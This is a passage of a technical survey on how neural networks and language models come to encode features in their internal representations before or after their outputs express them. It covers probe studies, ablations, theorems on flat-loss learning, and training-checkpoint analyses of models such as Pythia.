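Naidu and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer at each token position where a feature is defined. They used 10,000 held-out examples for fitting and 1,000 others for testing, and compared the results with an untrained baseline. Before the loss dropped, probes could read the carry at early positions in addition and multiplication. They could also read the queue of nodes waiting for a visit in breadth-first search, which visits a graph's nodes in order of their distance from a starting node. The queue became readable at later positions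 first. Naidu and colleagues call these features "quiet", and they call features that appeared during or after the drop, such as the next input bit in addition, "loud". This order fits the parity explanation, since knowing the carry helps only when the input bits are available too.

To test whether the network uses a feature, they removed it from the activations. If a probe computes w·x + b, the nearest point at which it gives both answers a probability of one half is

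x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w.

They replaced x with x* at each position and measured the network's loss. For comparison, they also removed random directions.

| Task | Feature | Loss before | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | <0.0001 | 0.031 | <0.0001 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | <0.0001 | 0.046 | <0.0001 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next input bit | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
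| Addition, 32 bits | Next input bit | <0.0001 | 0.789 | <0.0001 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

The network clearly uses most of these directions, but removing some does much more damage than removing others. A wrong token has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a mean loss of 0.031 per token means that at most 4.5% of tokens are wrong. The 16-bit network therefore still gets nearly all of its answer bits right without the carry direction. A loss of 0.789 is worse than guessing every bit at random. Removing the next input bit had no effect in 16-bit addition, which may mean that the network also stores this information in another direction.

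The near-zero starting losses show that these addition networks had already solved the task, so the ablations are evidence that finished networks use the features, but not that the features present during the plateau caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features became harder to read again at the largest budgets. A more direct test would remove the carry direction throughout the plateau and check whether that delayed the drop.

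These experiments also don't measure a probe-output gap, because the probe predicts the carry while the network must output the sum. They show only that the network had computed part of the solution.

### Correct answers at a constant loss

Three preprints from autumn 2026 prove that features can improve while the loss is nearly flat. Akash Kumar is the sole author of two and a co-author of the third. All three disclose that AI tools helped with the proofs. None has the independent confirmation that the parity results have had time to receive.

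The preprint with Sankaranarayanan returns to modular addition. Once every training answer is correct, the cross-entropy measures only how confident the network is. If a penalty on large weights stops the confidence from growing, the loss can settle well above zero while the features continue to change.

The training method also keeps the weights moving. In ordinary gradient descent, steps shrink as the gradient does. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan instead use a polar update, which takes the singular value decomposition UΣZᵀ of the gradient of the hidden weights, sets all the positive singular values to 1 and rescales the result to a fixed length. Apart from the effect of the weight penalty, each step therefore has the same length, however small the gradient.

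They measure the features in two ways. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on the remainder of a + b. It would be 1 if every hidden unit responded only to the answer. For the second, they fit a new linear readout on the training pairs and test it on the held-out pairs. The network itself never uses this readout.

The main experiment used 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on 768 pairs for p = 31, with the other 193 pairs held out for testing. The period to examine, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, was chosen before these networks were run. Throughout that period, every network had 100% training accuracy, and its training loss stayed around 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

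The new readout had reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs by update 6,500, while the networks first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Both were tested on the same questions with the same labels, so the probe-output gap was real, and it lasted about 3,000 to 5,000 updates. The new readout was built without labels from the held-out pairs, which makes the result more convincing than one from a probe trained on examples of the task the network was failing.

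The flat loss, however, depends on careful tuning. On a stricter criterion, the one-layer networks succeeded in 9 of 10 runs at p = 23 and 4 of 10 at p = 31, but in none at 47, 61 or 101. Networks with three to five hidden layers succeeded in 117 of 120 runs at p = 31. With otherwise the same settings, no runs succeeded when the prime was changed to 23, the width was doubled, or normalised gradients replaced the polar steps. The networks trained with normalised gradients still learned to answer new pairs, but their loss fell at the same time.

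In a transformer, it was less clear where the information was. Its training loss fell by 7% to 10% as held-out accuracy rose. When the researchers multiplied the outputs by an adjustable factor that slowly shrank, the loss instead rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. The new readout lagged behind the network's own answers in every run. When restricted to the eight strongest frequencies, it led them by a median of about 700 updates, but the network's own scores led by a similar amount when restricted to the same frequencies. The outputs therefore already contained the general rule, but memorised terms hid it.

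### What the modular-addition theorems assume

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. In one, the training set contains the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half of all pairs. For any prime p of at least 101 and a hidden layer of at least p(p² + 3)/2 units, they construct starting weights for which training raises held-out accuracy from zero to 100%. Throughout, every training answer is correct and the loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss from guessing. The Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998.

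The starting weights divide the hidden units into three groups. The first, the core, classifies every training pair correctly by a small margin. The second responds only to held-out pairs and pushes their answers in the wrong direction. The third doesn't affect the outputs, and its activity is unrelated to the sum. The weight penalty shrinks the second and third groups until the core determines the answers. The network improves because this harmful and irrelevant activity fades, but the training loss doesn't show the improvement.

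The other theorem uses a random training set that includes each pair with probability 0.8. For sufficiently large primes, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training pairs, the loss stays within 5% of a positive level that can be chosen as small as one likes. A new readout is accurate from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the end of the period. The hidden layer has p²(p − 1)² units, which would be about 102 million for p = 101. Its features can represent every function of a and b even before training, so training only changes which solution the new readout finds.

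Both theorems therefore prove that the separation is possible. They don't show that ordinary random weights lead to the special starting points, so the experiments are better evidence that the separation can happen in practice.

### Why a flat loss can follow from the step length

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) examines fixed-length steps in simpler settings. Suppose a model has two weights with errors e₁ and e₂, and its loss is e₁² + 0.001e₂². Each step follows the gradient but always has length 0.3. The first error soon alternates between +0.15 and −0.15 because every step overshoots the minimum, and this adds a constant 0.0225 to the loss.

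The second error shrinks by about 0.2% per step. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.37 after 500 steps, but the total loss falls by less than 4% because this error is in a direction that contributes little to the loss. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would take smaller steps near the minimum and remove the constant part.

The main experiments use neural networks called students, which learn to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher. The teacher responds to only a few directions in the input. To find which directions a student f responds to, Kumar computes the average gradient outer product,

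G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x_i) describes how the output changes with each input coordinate. The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that affect the output most. Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between these directions and the teacher's, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

In all 33 teacher configurations, the loss oscillated for thousands of steps. In 29 of them, alignment with the teacher's weakest direction was still rising in the second half of training. But for three of the more complex teachers, that alignment ended below 0.2, so a long plateau did not guarantee full recovery.

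To test whether the student could have made better predictions, Kumar restricted its hidden weights to the main directions of G and fitted a new readout. In the six clearest configurations, the student's original training loss was 5 to 11 times as high as the loss after these changes. This shows that the learned directions were useful, but the original readout may not have been the only obstacle, because the restriction also changed the features.

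The freezing experiments give the most direct evidence about the cause. Kumar trained only the first layer of deep student networks. At depths of 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, the average of successive losses stayed within 5% in almost all runs, while alignment with the weakest direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53. At depth 8, also training the later layers, with smaller steps than the first, lowered the loss by 8% to 14%. Freezing the later layers partway through training restored the plateau, and unfreezing them ended it.

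Later layers that don't adapt can therefore prevent better features from lowering the loss. The step rule also matters, since the loss fell when gradient descent or Adam, a widely used optimiser, trained the first layer alone. The plateau in deep students also broke down with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and with the approximate polar calculation in Muon, the practical optimiser that inspired these experiments. Whether the effect occurs in large models trained with Muon is an open question.

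Kumar also proves a version for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs with at least 64 dimensions for each teacher direction, exact gradients over all possible inputs, initial weights that are large relative to the step, and small, fixed readout weights. It also assumes an added constant that keeps the average output correct at every step. Under these conditions, the leading directions of G match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value, and the loss falls later. The loss plateaus because the readout weights are small, so even a large change in the hidden layer has little effect on the output at first.

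### Learning while the outputs are small

*Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) shows that such a plateau can occur without polar steps or a frozen readout. All the weights of a two-layer network train together by ordinary gradient descent from very small random values. Multiplying every weight by 0.01 multiplies the output by 0.0001, because the output depends on the product of the two layers. The hidden weights can turn towards the right directions while the output stays close to zero and the loss stays close to that of a network that always outputs zero.

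For teachers from a particular family of cubic-like functions, Kumar proves that three things happen in the same training run with high probability. Alignment with the teacher's weakest direction rises by at least 0.5 during the plateau. The squared error after fitting a new readout falls by more than 0.399, on a scale where always outputting zero gives an error of 1. The network's own loss then falls below every value it had during the plateau. The new readout has the same limits on its weights each time, so the drop in its error can't come from allowing larger weights later.

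The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and exact gradients over their whole distribution, which amounts to unlimited data. The network and input dimension must also be large enough, and the required initial weights and steps may be far too small for practical use. For networks with SwiGLU units, which multiply two signals and are common in language models, Kumar proves a weaker result for a wider range of teachers. The leading direction comes close to the teacher's as the initial weights approach zero, but this result doesn't cover the other directions or prove that the loss later falls.

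Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the theorems don't cover. With 16 inputs, 32 hidden units and a teacher outside the theorem's family, average alignment with the weakest direction rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in 200 updates. The error after fitting a new readout fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the network's own loss stayed near 1.

Kumar uses G to study features, but G is a property of the network's output function. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change G's eigenvectors. When alignment rises during the plateau, the outputs have therefore started to vary along the right directions, though only by very small amounts. Someone could detect this by measuring the outputs precisely enough, without looking inside the network. The loss barely changes because it measures the size of the remaining error.

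### Eight tasks in six sizes of transformer

The theorems cover specially chosen networks and tasks. In the preprint *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for early signs of learning in a wider range of networks and tasks. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gave 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a task as acquired once a model's accuracy was at least 50% at three successive checkpoints.

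The table gives the training step at which three of the models acquired the middle level of each task.

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five tokens | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Reverse five tokens | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Compare two-digit numbers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Parity of six bits | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Sort five numbers | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
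| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Multiply one digit by two | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

Billa computed RankMe, the smooth count of directions in use, at each checkpoint from the last layer's activations on 200 examples of each task. RankMe fell sharply between about steps 200 and 1,000 for every task and model, then recovered. It fell most in the layers nearest the output and least in the earliest layers. For modular arithmetic, it dropped to about 2 in models of every size.

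Billa calls a measure a precursor if it reaches its turning point before the model learns the task. RankMe did so for all the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). Models learned the easy tasks while RankMe was falling or soon afterwards, so there was usually no clear interval between its turning point and the learning. In the smallest model, a measure of how varied the gradients were turned before the task was learned in only 38% of cases, and an estimate of the complexity of the loss around the current weights had no distinct turning point.

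The 100% success rate mostly follows from the definitions. RankMe reaches its minimum by about step 1,000 on every task, and Billa classifies tasks as hard if models learn them after this early phase. Any event in the first 1,000 steps would therefore precede their acquisition just as reliably. A useful warning sign should also be absent when learning fails, but the smallest model went through the same collapse on multiplication and never acquired the hardest level.

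It is also unclear what the minimum means. Billa suggests it reflects how many dimensions a task needs, and notes that two Fourier components can be enough for modular arithmetic. But the models reached this minimum thousands of steps before they could do modular arithmetic. The low count may instead mean they were giving nearly the same few answers to every question.

Billa then applied RankMe to three Pythia language models. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest of the three, RankMe's turning point came about 49,000 steps before the model learned to make a set of logical deductions, such as concluding from "All dogs are animals" and "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal. There was no such delay on easier tests. This is the study's only evidence of a long delay in a general language model, and it comes from one test with 26 questions. The model got half of them right at the end of training, and the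 small number of questions makes the margin of error nearly 20 percentage points either way.

It is also uncertain when the model learned to make the deductions. For Pythia, Billa used the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In the small transformers, log-probability passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%, usually when accuracy was still between 0 and 15%. The 49,000 steps are therefore the interval between two internal or probabilistic changes, not the time until the model could reliably make the deductions.

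### One token or the whole answer

Billa's linear probes give more direct evidence about whether the model's activations contained the answer before the model could output it. At each checkpoint, Billa fitted a logistic regression to the last layer's activations to predict the answer's next correct token. These probes could predict correct tokens at checkpoints where the model could not yet do the task.

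Comparing these scores requires care because the probe predicts one token at a time, while the task requires getting the whole answer right. If an answer has m tokens and each is independently right with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q^m.

Suppose a probe gets 75% of the digits right in sums with three digits. By this formula, it would get 0.75³, or 42%, of the whole sums right. A model that answers 43% of the sums correctly would then be doing about as well as the probe, although 75% and 43% look far apart. If a probe gets 81% of the tokens right when copying five-token strings, it would copy 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the whole strings correctly. A model that copied none correctly would be well behind the probe.

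The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often occur together, so it is only a guide. Without that assumption, a probe that gets 75% of the digits right in three-digit sums could get between 25% and 75% of the sums right. A probe that gets 81% of the tokens right in five-token strings makes an average of 0.95 errors per string, so it must get at least 5% of the strings completely right. The gap for copying would therefore remain whatever the pattern of errors, while the one for addition might be entirely due to the scoring.

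Spelling can inflate the probe's score further. Billa's models read and write one character at a time. If they had to answer a parity question with ODD or EVEN, only the first letter would depend on the parity, because O is always followed by DD and E by VEN. With equal numbers of the two answers, a probe with no information about parity could guess the first letter, fill in the rest from the spelling, and get 6 out of 7 letters (86%) right, but only half the words.

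A fair comparison would give the model the same correct preceding characters that the probe gets and score its next character the same way. For words such as ODD and EVEN, it would count only the first letter. Copying also needs a baseline from an untrained model, because the correct tokens are already in the input and even random layers may pass some of them to the last layer.

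## In what order do language models come to encode and express what they learn?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Every token in the training text provides a labelled example. As with an image classifier, the model's last representation can therefore contain information that the readout does not yet turn into correct predictions.

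Most text could continue in several ways, so even an ideal model would often get the next token wrong. Text also has no labels for grammar, meaning or truth, so a model never has to output the category "noun", just as an image classifier has no output for "animal". Researchers can look for such categories in h with a probe. To test whether the outputs reflect a category, they need a question whose answer depends on it. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

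### Grammar before facts

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time, on 227 million tokens from Wikipedia. They first tried to track its progress after each epoch by using small classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from the network's hidden layers. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, although the network's predictions and representations changed a great deal, so they concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying learning.

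That conclusion was probably too broad. The classifiers could score well by memorising each word's usual tag. Measurements were also taken only at the end of each epoch, so the classifiers' scores may have reached their maximum before the first measurement, while the network was still reading the training text for the first time.

Saphra and Lopez instead compared the language model with separate networks that they had trained to predict a label for the next word. Their method, SVCCA, takes the activations A and B of two networks on the same words and keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each. It then looks for weightings w and v that maximise

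ρ = corr(Aw, Bv),

and repeats this for further directions. A score near 1 means that the two networks encode much the same information, up to a linear transformation. In practice, two language models that differed only in their initial weights reached about 0.64.

In the recurrent layers, the language model most resembled the network that predicted parts of speech and was consistently less similar to networks that predicted semantic categories. It was least similar to the network that predicted topic, meaning which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from, and this similarity was the slowest to settle. The language model resembled that network even less than it resembled one trained on shuffled topics, so this method showed little sign of topic. Saphra and Lopez suggest that topic comes late because it depends on words further back, which the model gradually becomes better at retaining.

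Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) covered more kinds of knowledge in a larger study, *Probing Across Time*. They retrained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and tested 62 checkpoints over a million updates. For grammar, they trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to label parts of speech and links between words. They also checked whether the model's outputs gave a grammatical sentence a higher score than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Their tests of facts, common sense and reasoning used only the outputs, for instance by having the model fill in a person's birthplace.

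The classifiers made 97% of their improvement within the first 20% of the updates. On most of the grammar tests that used the model's outputs, the model improved at least as fast as the classifiers. On most of the factual and commonsense tests, it needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It learned little of what the reasoning tests measured. It stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects, and its best score on a test of words such as "always" and "never" came before any training.

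Grammar therefore came early in both the hidden states and the outputs. Liu and colleagues tested facts only through the outputs, so the model could have encoded some of them long before it could state them. They could also have missed a short delay between encoding grammar and expressing it, because only about a dozen checkpoints fall within the first 12,800 updates, when a gap like the one for subject number in Pythia-6.9B might appear and close.

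Other studies found a similar order. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models' early predictions follow the frequencies of single words and then of word pairs. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) used trained classifiers throughout, so it gives better evidence about encoding. In its RoBERTa models, accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure peaked early, while accuracy on names and on who did what to whom kept improving. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12b on constructions that contrast two phrases, such as "not to mention". The model learned their form before their meaning, and its general world knowledge improved about as gradually as its grasp of their meaning.

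Repetition may explain much of this order. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Each encounter with a fact raised the probability of the correct completion, but the probability partly fell back before the next encounter. A fact that seldom appears in the training text would therefore take longer to learn than subject-verb agreement, which appears in a large share of English sentences.

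### Sounds, words and sentences

Classifiers treat "noun" and "verb" as separate labels, but linguists also describe how closely sounds, words and parts of sentences are related. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint, tested whether networks learn these relations. They defined a distance d_ij between two items in three ways:

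- for vowels, the number of articulatory features, such as tongue position, on which they differ;
- for nouns, the number of WordNet links between them;
- for words in a sentence, the number of links between them in its grammatical tree.

They then fitted a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning had designed for grammar. It looks for a matrix B that minimises

Σ | ‖(h_i − h_j)B‖² − d_ij |

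over pairs of items. Multiplying by B keeps up to 200 directions of the representation, and the probe succeeds if squared distances along those directions match the linguistic ones. Its score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances on new items.

The main checkpoint study used Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns from speech recordings by filling in masked stretches. Vowel structure developed first, then a weak version of noun structure, then grammatical structure, with each stage needing roughly ten times as much speech as the one before. Vowel structure clearly came from training on English. The network trained on English scored 0.75, an untrained one scored 0.2, and networks trained on music or environmental sounds also did poorly.

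The noun stage is much less certain. Speech networks scored only about 0.1, compared with 0.29 for the text model Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 for the larger Llama 2. Networks trained on French or music scored about as high as those trained on English, probably because related nouns such as "dog" and "hunting dog" can sound alike. The comparison of stages also rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes a rise to 0.1 look as large as a rise to 0.75. Orhan and colleagues regard the question of whether networks learn word meaning or grammar first as unresolved.

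The grammar scores, 0.76 for speech and 0.81 for Pythia-1.4B, are higher but also need a control, because a probe can do fairly well by placing each word close to its neighbours in the sentence. Probes of networks trained on music or French did little more than that, whereas the distances in English-trained networks matched the grammatical tree better than they matched word order. The best-supported result is therefore that vowel structure develops before grammatical structure.

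In image classifiers, broad categories emerge before narrow ones, but Orhan and colleagues did not find this order for categories of noun. They also did not test the networks' outputs, so their results do not show when the networks' predictions began to depend on any of these structures.

### A signal that the model cannot yet report

Comparing a probe with a model's answers on the same trials can reveal a delay that separate tests would miss. He and his colleagues made this comparison for subject number and found the probe ahead of the answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a larger gap in a model with 32 billion parameters. The experimenters added an artificial signal to the model's activations at one of several locations and asked the model to identify the location, which it would get right 11.1% of the time by guessing.

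After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the location in 98.3% of trials, while the model answered correctly in 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the main phase of training on text, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

The probe's early success is weak evidence of learning, because the experimenters had put the signal into the network themselves. Even when the network had random weights, a probe with the same settings found the location in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. After the first 8.4 billion tokens, the model mostly gained the ability to turn the signal into an answer. The size of the gap also depends on the layer and the strength of the added signal.

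### Remembering which task belongs to whom

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, study information that the model gets from the prompt. Each prompt contains a list of names with a task for each, distracting text and a question about one person's task. The pairings are new every time, so the model cannot answer from memory of its training data. With six pairs, choosing a listed task at random is right 16.7% of the time.

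The preprint follows Pythia-1.4B through pretraining and sorts its wrong answers by whether a probe picks the right task and by whether the model gives that task a probability of at least 1/6 among the six listed.

| Training step | Wrong answers (of 400) | Probe right, probability below 1/6 | Probe right, probability 1/6 or more | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 64 | 11 | 255 |
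| 8,000 | 321 | 64 | 10 | 247 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 134 | 22 | 150 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 147 | 78 | 47 |

The model's accuracy rose only from 17.5% to 32%, but the share of its errors on which the probe was right rose from 23% to 83%. The number of cases in which the probe was right but the model gave the correct task a low probability rose from 64 to 147. In this sense, the model got worse at expressing what a probe could read, because the readable information grew much faster than the number of correct answers.

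The outputs were improving too. At step 1,000, the model gave the right task a probability of at least 1/6 in 15% of the errors where the probe was right and 13% of those where the probe was wrong. By the end, the figures were 35% and 15%, so the model was now much more likely to give the right task that much probability when the probe was right, even though it still gave another task more.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the table does not follow individual prompts, because the saved results do not identify them. They also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the last layer reached about 38%, or 2.3 times the guessing rate, while a probe on the best layer scored 32 percentage points higher. Much of the apparent gap between probe and output therefore arises between the middle of the network and its last layer.

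The outputs can also contain information about the right task while giving that task a low probability. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, and the network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. It always picks 0, but the score for 1 still reveals Z. To test for this, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the last representation and another on the model's scores for all 25 possible tasks, each with only about 20 examples per task. When the model was wrong at the final checkpoint, the decoders identified the right task 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, respectively. Neither did much better than guessing among the six listed tasks, so the test was too weak to show whether the representation contained more information than the scores.

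A second implementation with separate analysis code gives the clearest learning curves. It used the same trials and the same layer at every public checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's accuracy reached 61.0%. The gap between the two grew by about 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training (95% interval roughly 13 to 28).

The evidence supports faster improvement in the representation and a higher final level, but it does not clearly show that the probe started to improve earlier. The estimated delay between the two onsets corresponded to about 15% more training, and the interval included zero. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset may have come before the measurements began.

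Probe accuracy also varied with model size. Probes on the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models stayed near the guessing rate, while those on models with at least a billion parameters reached about 65% to 71% in a separate analysis. Some of the preprint's code and data are not public, so others cannot fully check these figures.

Reading a pairing from the prompt is also easier than keeping track of changes. In a test of fully trained models, where objects moved between boxes, probes recovered the original contents 54% to 87% of the time but the current contents at most 29% of the time. The probes mostly detected what the prompt stated rather than something the model had worked out.

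### A weak signal before multi-step reasoning

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests a network on questions about a small invented world in which each entity has fixed relations to others. The answers do not appear in the prompt. A two-hop question might ask for the teacher of Anna's mother, and a three-hop question adds another relation. The network has 30 million parameters and applies the same four layers repeatedly before answering.

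At one point in training, the network's accuracy on new two-hop questions was 0.025, the same as guessing among 40 possible answers, but a measure of how strongly its internal activity depended on a question's content was 93.25. That was higher than the 88.5 scored by the control for how the network parsed the question. It was also 3.75 points above 89.5, the level Lam-Muir had set in advance as what other explanations might account for. Lam-Muir describes the result as a local observation about order, not as a date at which the network acquired a mechanism.

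Probes for the answer itself also found something, though not much. They tested only questions that the network had not yet answered correctly.

| Form of the questions | Trained network (%) | Untrained network (%) | Answer-frequency baseline (%) | Best of 1,000 shuffled runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-like sentences | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Abstract symbols | 10.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

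The trained network clearly beat every control with symbols, but with sentences it scored less than one point above what answer frequencies could explain, and at least one shuffled run did better. In both cases, all the correct predictions came from about half the possible answers or fewer. A probe that is right one time in ten is evidence that the network has partial information about the answer, not a finished solution that it fails to express.

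With English-like sentences, the network took 13,055 epochs to master three-hop questions and then only 8 more to master four-hop questions. While it was learning three-hop questions, its accuracy on four-hop questions never exceeded 3 in 40 and ended at zero. The network may have been learning something during this stage that later helped it answer four-hop questions, but Lam-Muir points out that the accuracy curve cannot show this.

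Results from probing throughout the long stage are hard to interpret because a question leaves the set of unanswered questions as soon as the network learns to answer it. Suppose a probe can read the answers to 50 of 100 unanswered questions. The network then learns to answer 40 of those 50, and the probe becomes able to read the answers to 5 of the other 50. The probe now succeeds on 15 of the 60 questions that remain, so its accuracy has fallen from 50% to 25%, although the number of answers it can read has risen from 50 to 55.

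To avoid this, a study needs to follow the same questions throughout. Lam-Muir found no set of unanswered questions that covered all 40 answers adequately across even two successive checkpoints, so it reported no curve. The table of Pythia's errors has a milder version of the same weakness, since the number of wrong answers fell from 330 to 272. Pythia's second set of measurements avoids the problem by including every trial, right or wrong.

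### Facts first, truth later

A model can also reach high accuracy before it forms a representation that one might expect it to need. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of facts. Each example gives a subject and an attribute, such as its capital city, followed by a second subject and attribute. In 99% of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the network should therefore be less confident about the second.

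The one-layer network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and gave the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples. A linear probe could not separate true contexts from false ones until about 7,500 batches.

The loss helps to explain the long interval. Guessing among the 512 attributes gives a loss of log 512, or 6.24. Memorising the facts without detecting false contexts lowers it to about 0.12. With many possible attributes, also detecting whether the context is true saves a further

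−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of true examples. At ρ = 0.99 this is only 0.056, so memorising the facts saves roughly a hundred times as much.

Detecting truth also depends on having memorised the facts. In a simplified version of the network, a subject and its stated attribute together add this vector to the representation:

α(e_x* − e_x) + β(u_g(x) − u_y).

Here g(x) is the memorised attribute of x, and x* is the subject that really has the stated attribute y. The vectors e stand for subjects, the vectors u are output directions for attributes, and α and β are positive weights. For a true statement, x* = x and g(x) = y, so the terms cancel. For a false one, a vector of squared length 2α² + 2β² remains. The network then rescales the representation to a fixed length, which enlarges its other parts when the statement is true. This makes truth linearly readable and the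 network more confident about the next fact. Before memorisation, the network has no stored attribute to compare with the stated one.

The network learned to recall facts early. It learned later to lower its confidence after a false statement, at about the same time as the probe began to detect false contexts, so here the outputs did not reflect truth before the internal representation did.

The separation is much less clear in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-6.9B with prompts in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false.

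| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUROC for true or false context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 |

Recall and truth detection rose together for most of training. The AUROC for truth detection was 0.38 at step 0, well below the chance level of 0.5, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a large model's training data. They also found no sign that rescaling creates the truth signal in Pythia, so the small network shows one way truth could become readable but doesn't establish how this happens in large models.

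### When gaps grow and when they shrink

Language models first learn frequent, local regularities such as parts of speech and agreement, then facts and relations of meaning. Multi-step reasoning comes late or not at all in the models these studies tested. The order is best established for grammar and facts. Small networks trained on artificial data are the only ones that clearly learn to recall facts before they explicitly encode whether a statement is true.

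Whether the gap between probe and output grows or shrinks during training depends on which of the two is improving faster. If both start near their baselines, the gap has to grow before it can shrink. Once the probe is close to its ceiling, further training can hardly widen the gap. The probe for the injected signal was already close to its ceiling after 8.4 billion tokens, so the rest of pretraining narrowed the gap. For the pairings of names and tasks, the probe kept improving, and the model's output was still 36 percentage points behind it when pretraining ended.

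Later training can again change what a model encodes and expresses. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared versions of OLMo-2-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Its failures on the pairing task fell from 194 to 58 in 400, and the probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, had a different effect on a related model learning to write code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a newly fitted probe showed no clear trend. In another comparison from the same kind of training, the accuracy of refitted probes also fell, from 86% to 79%, so the model may have lost some of the information as well as some of its ability to express it.

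## Why do the outputs lag behind the representation?

When a language model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", its answer depends on the difference between two scores. Let d be the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is". The margin m = h·d is then positive when "are" scores higher. Let y be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and write the representation as

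h = y s u + r.

Here u is a direction of length 1 that encodes number, s measures how strongly h encodes it, and r contains everything else about the prompt. The margin becomes

m = y s (u·d) + r·d.

A probe can use any direction, so it only needs s to be large compared with the variation of r along u. The network's answer also depends on u·d. If u·d is zero, the readout points in the wrong direction, and the margin contains no information about number, however large s is.

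If u·d is positive but small, number has too little effect on the margin. Suppose r·d is −3 for every prompt, because "is" is the more common word, and number adds +1 or −1. The margins are then −2 for plural subjects and −4 for singular ones. The network always answers "is" and scores 50% on a balanced test, although its margins separate the two groups perfectly.

The output can also lag because h lacks one of the features the output needs. In parity, for example, knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. In that case, no new readout of h can help.

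### How a score changes

The change in score is (h + Δh)·(w + Δw) − h·w, which expands to Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw. The change in margin expands the same way, with d in place of w.

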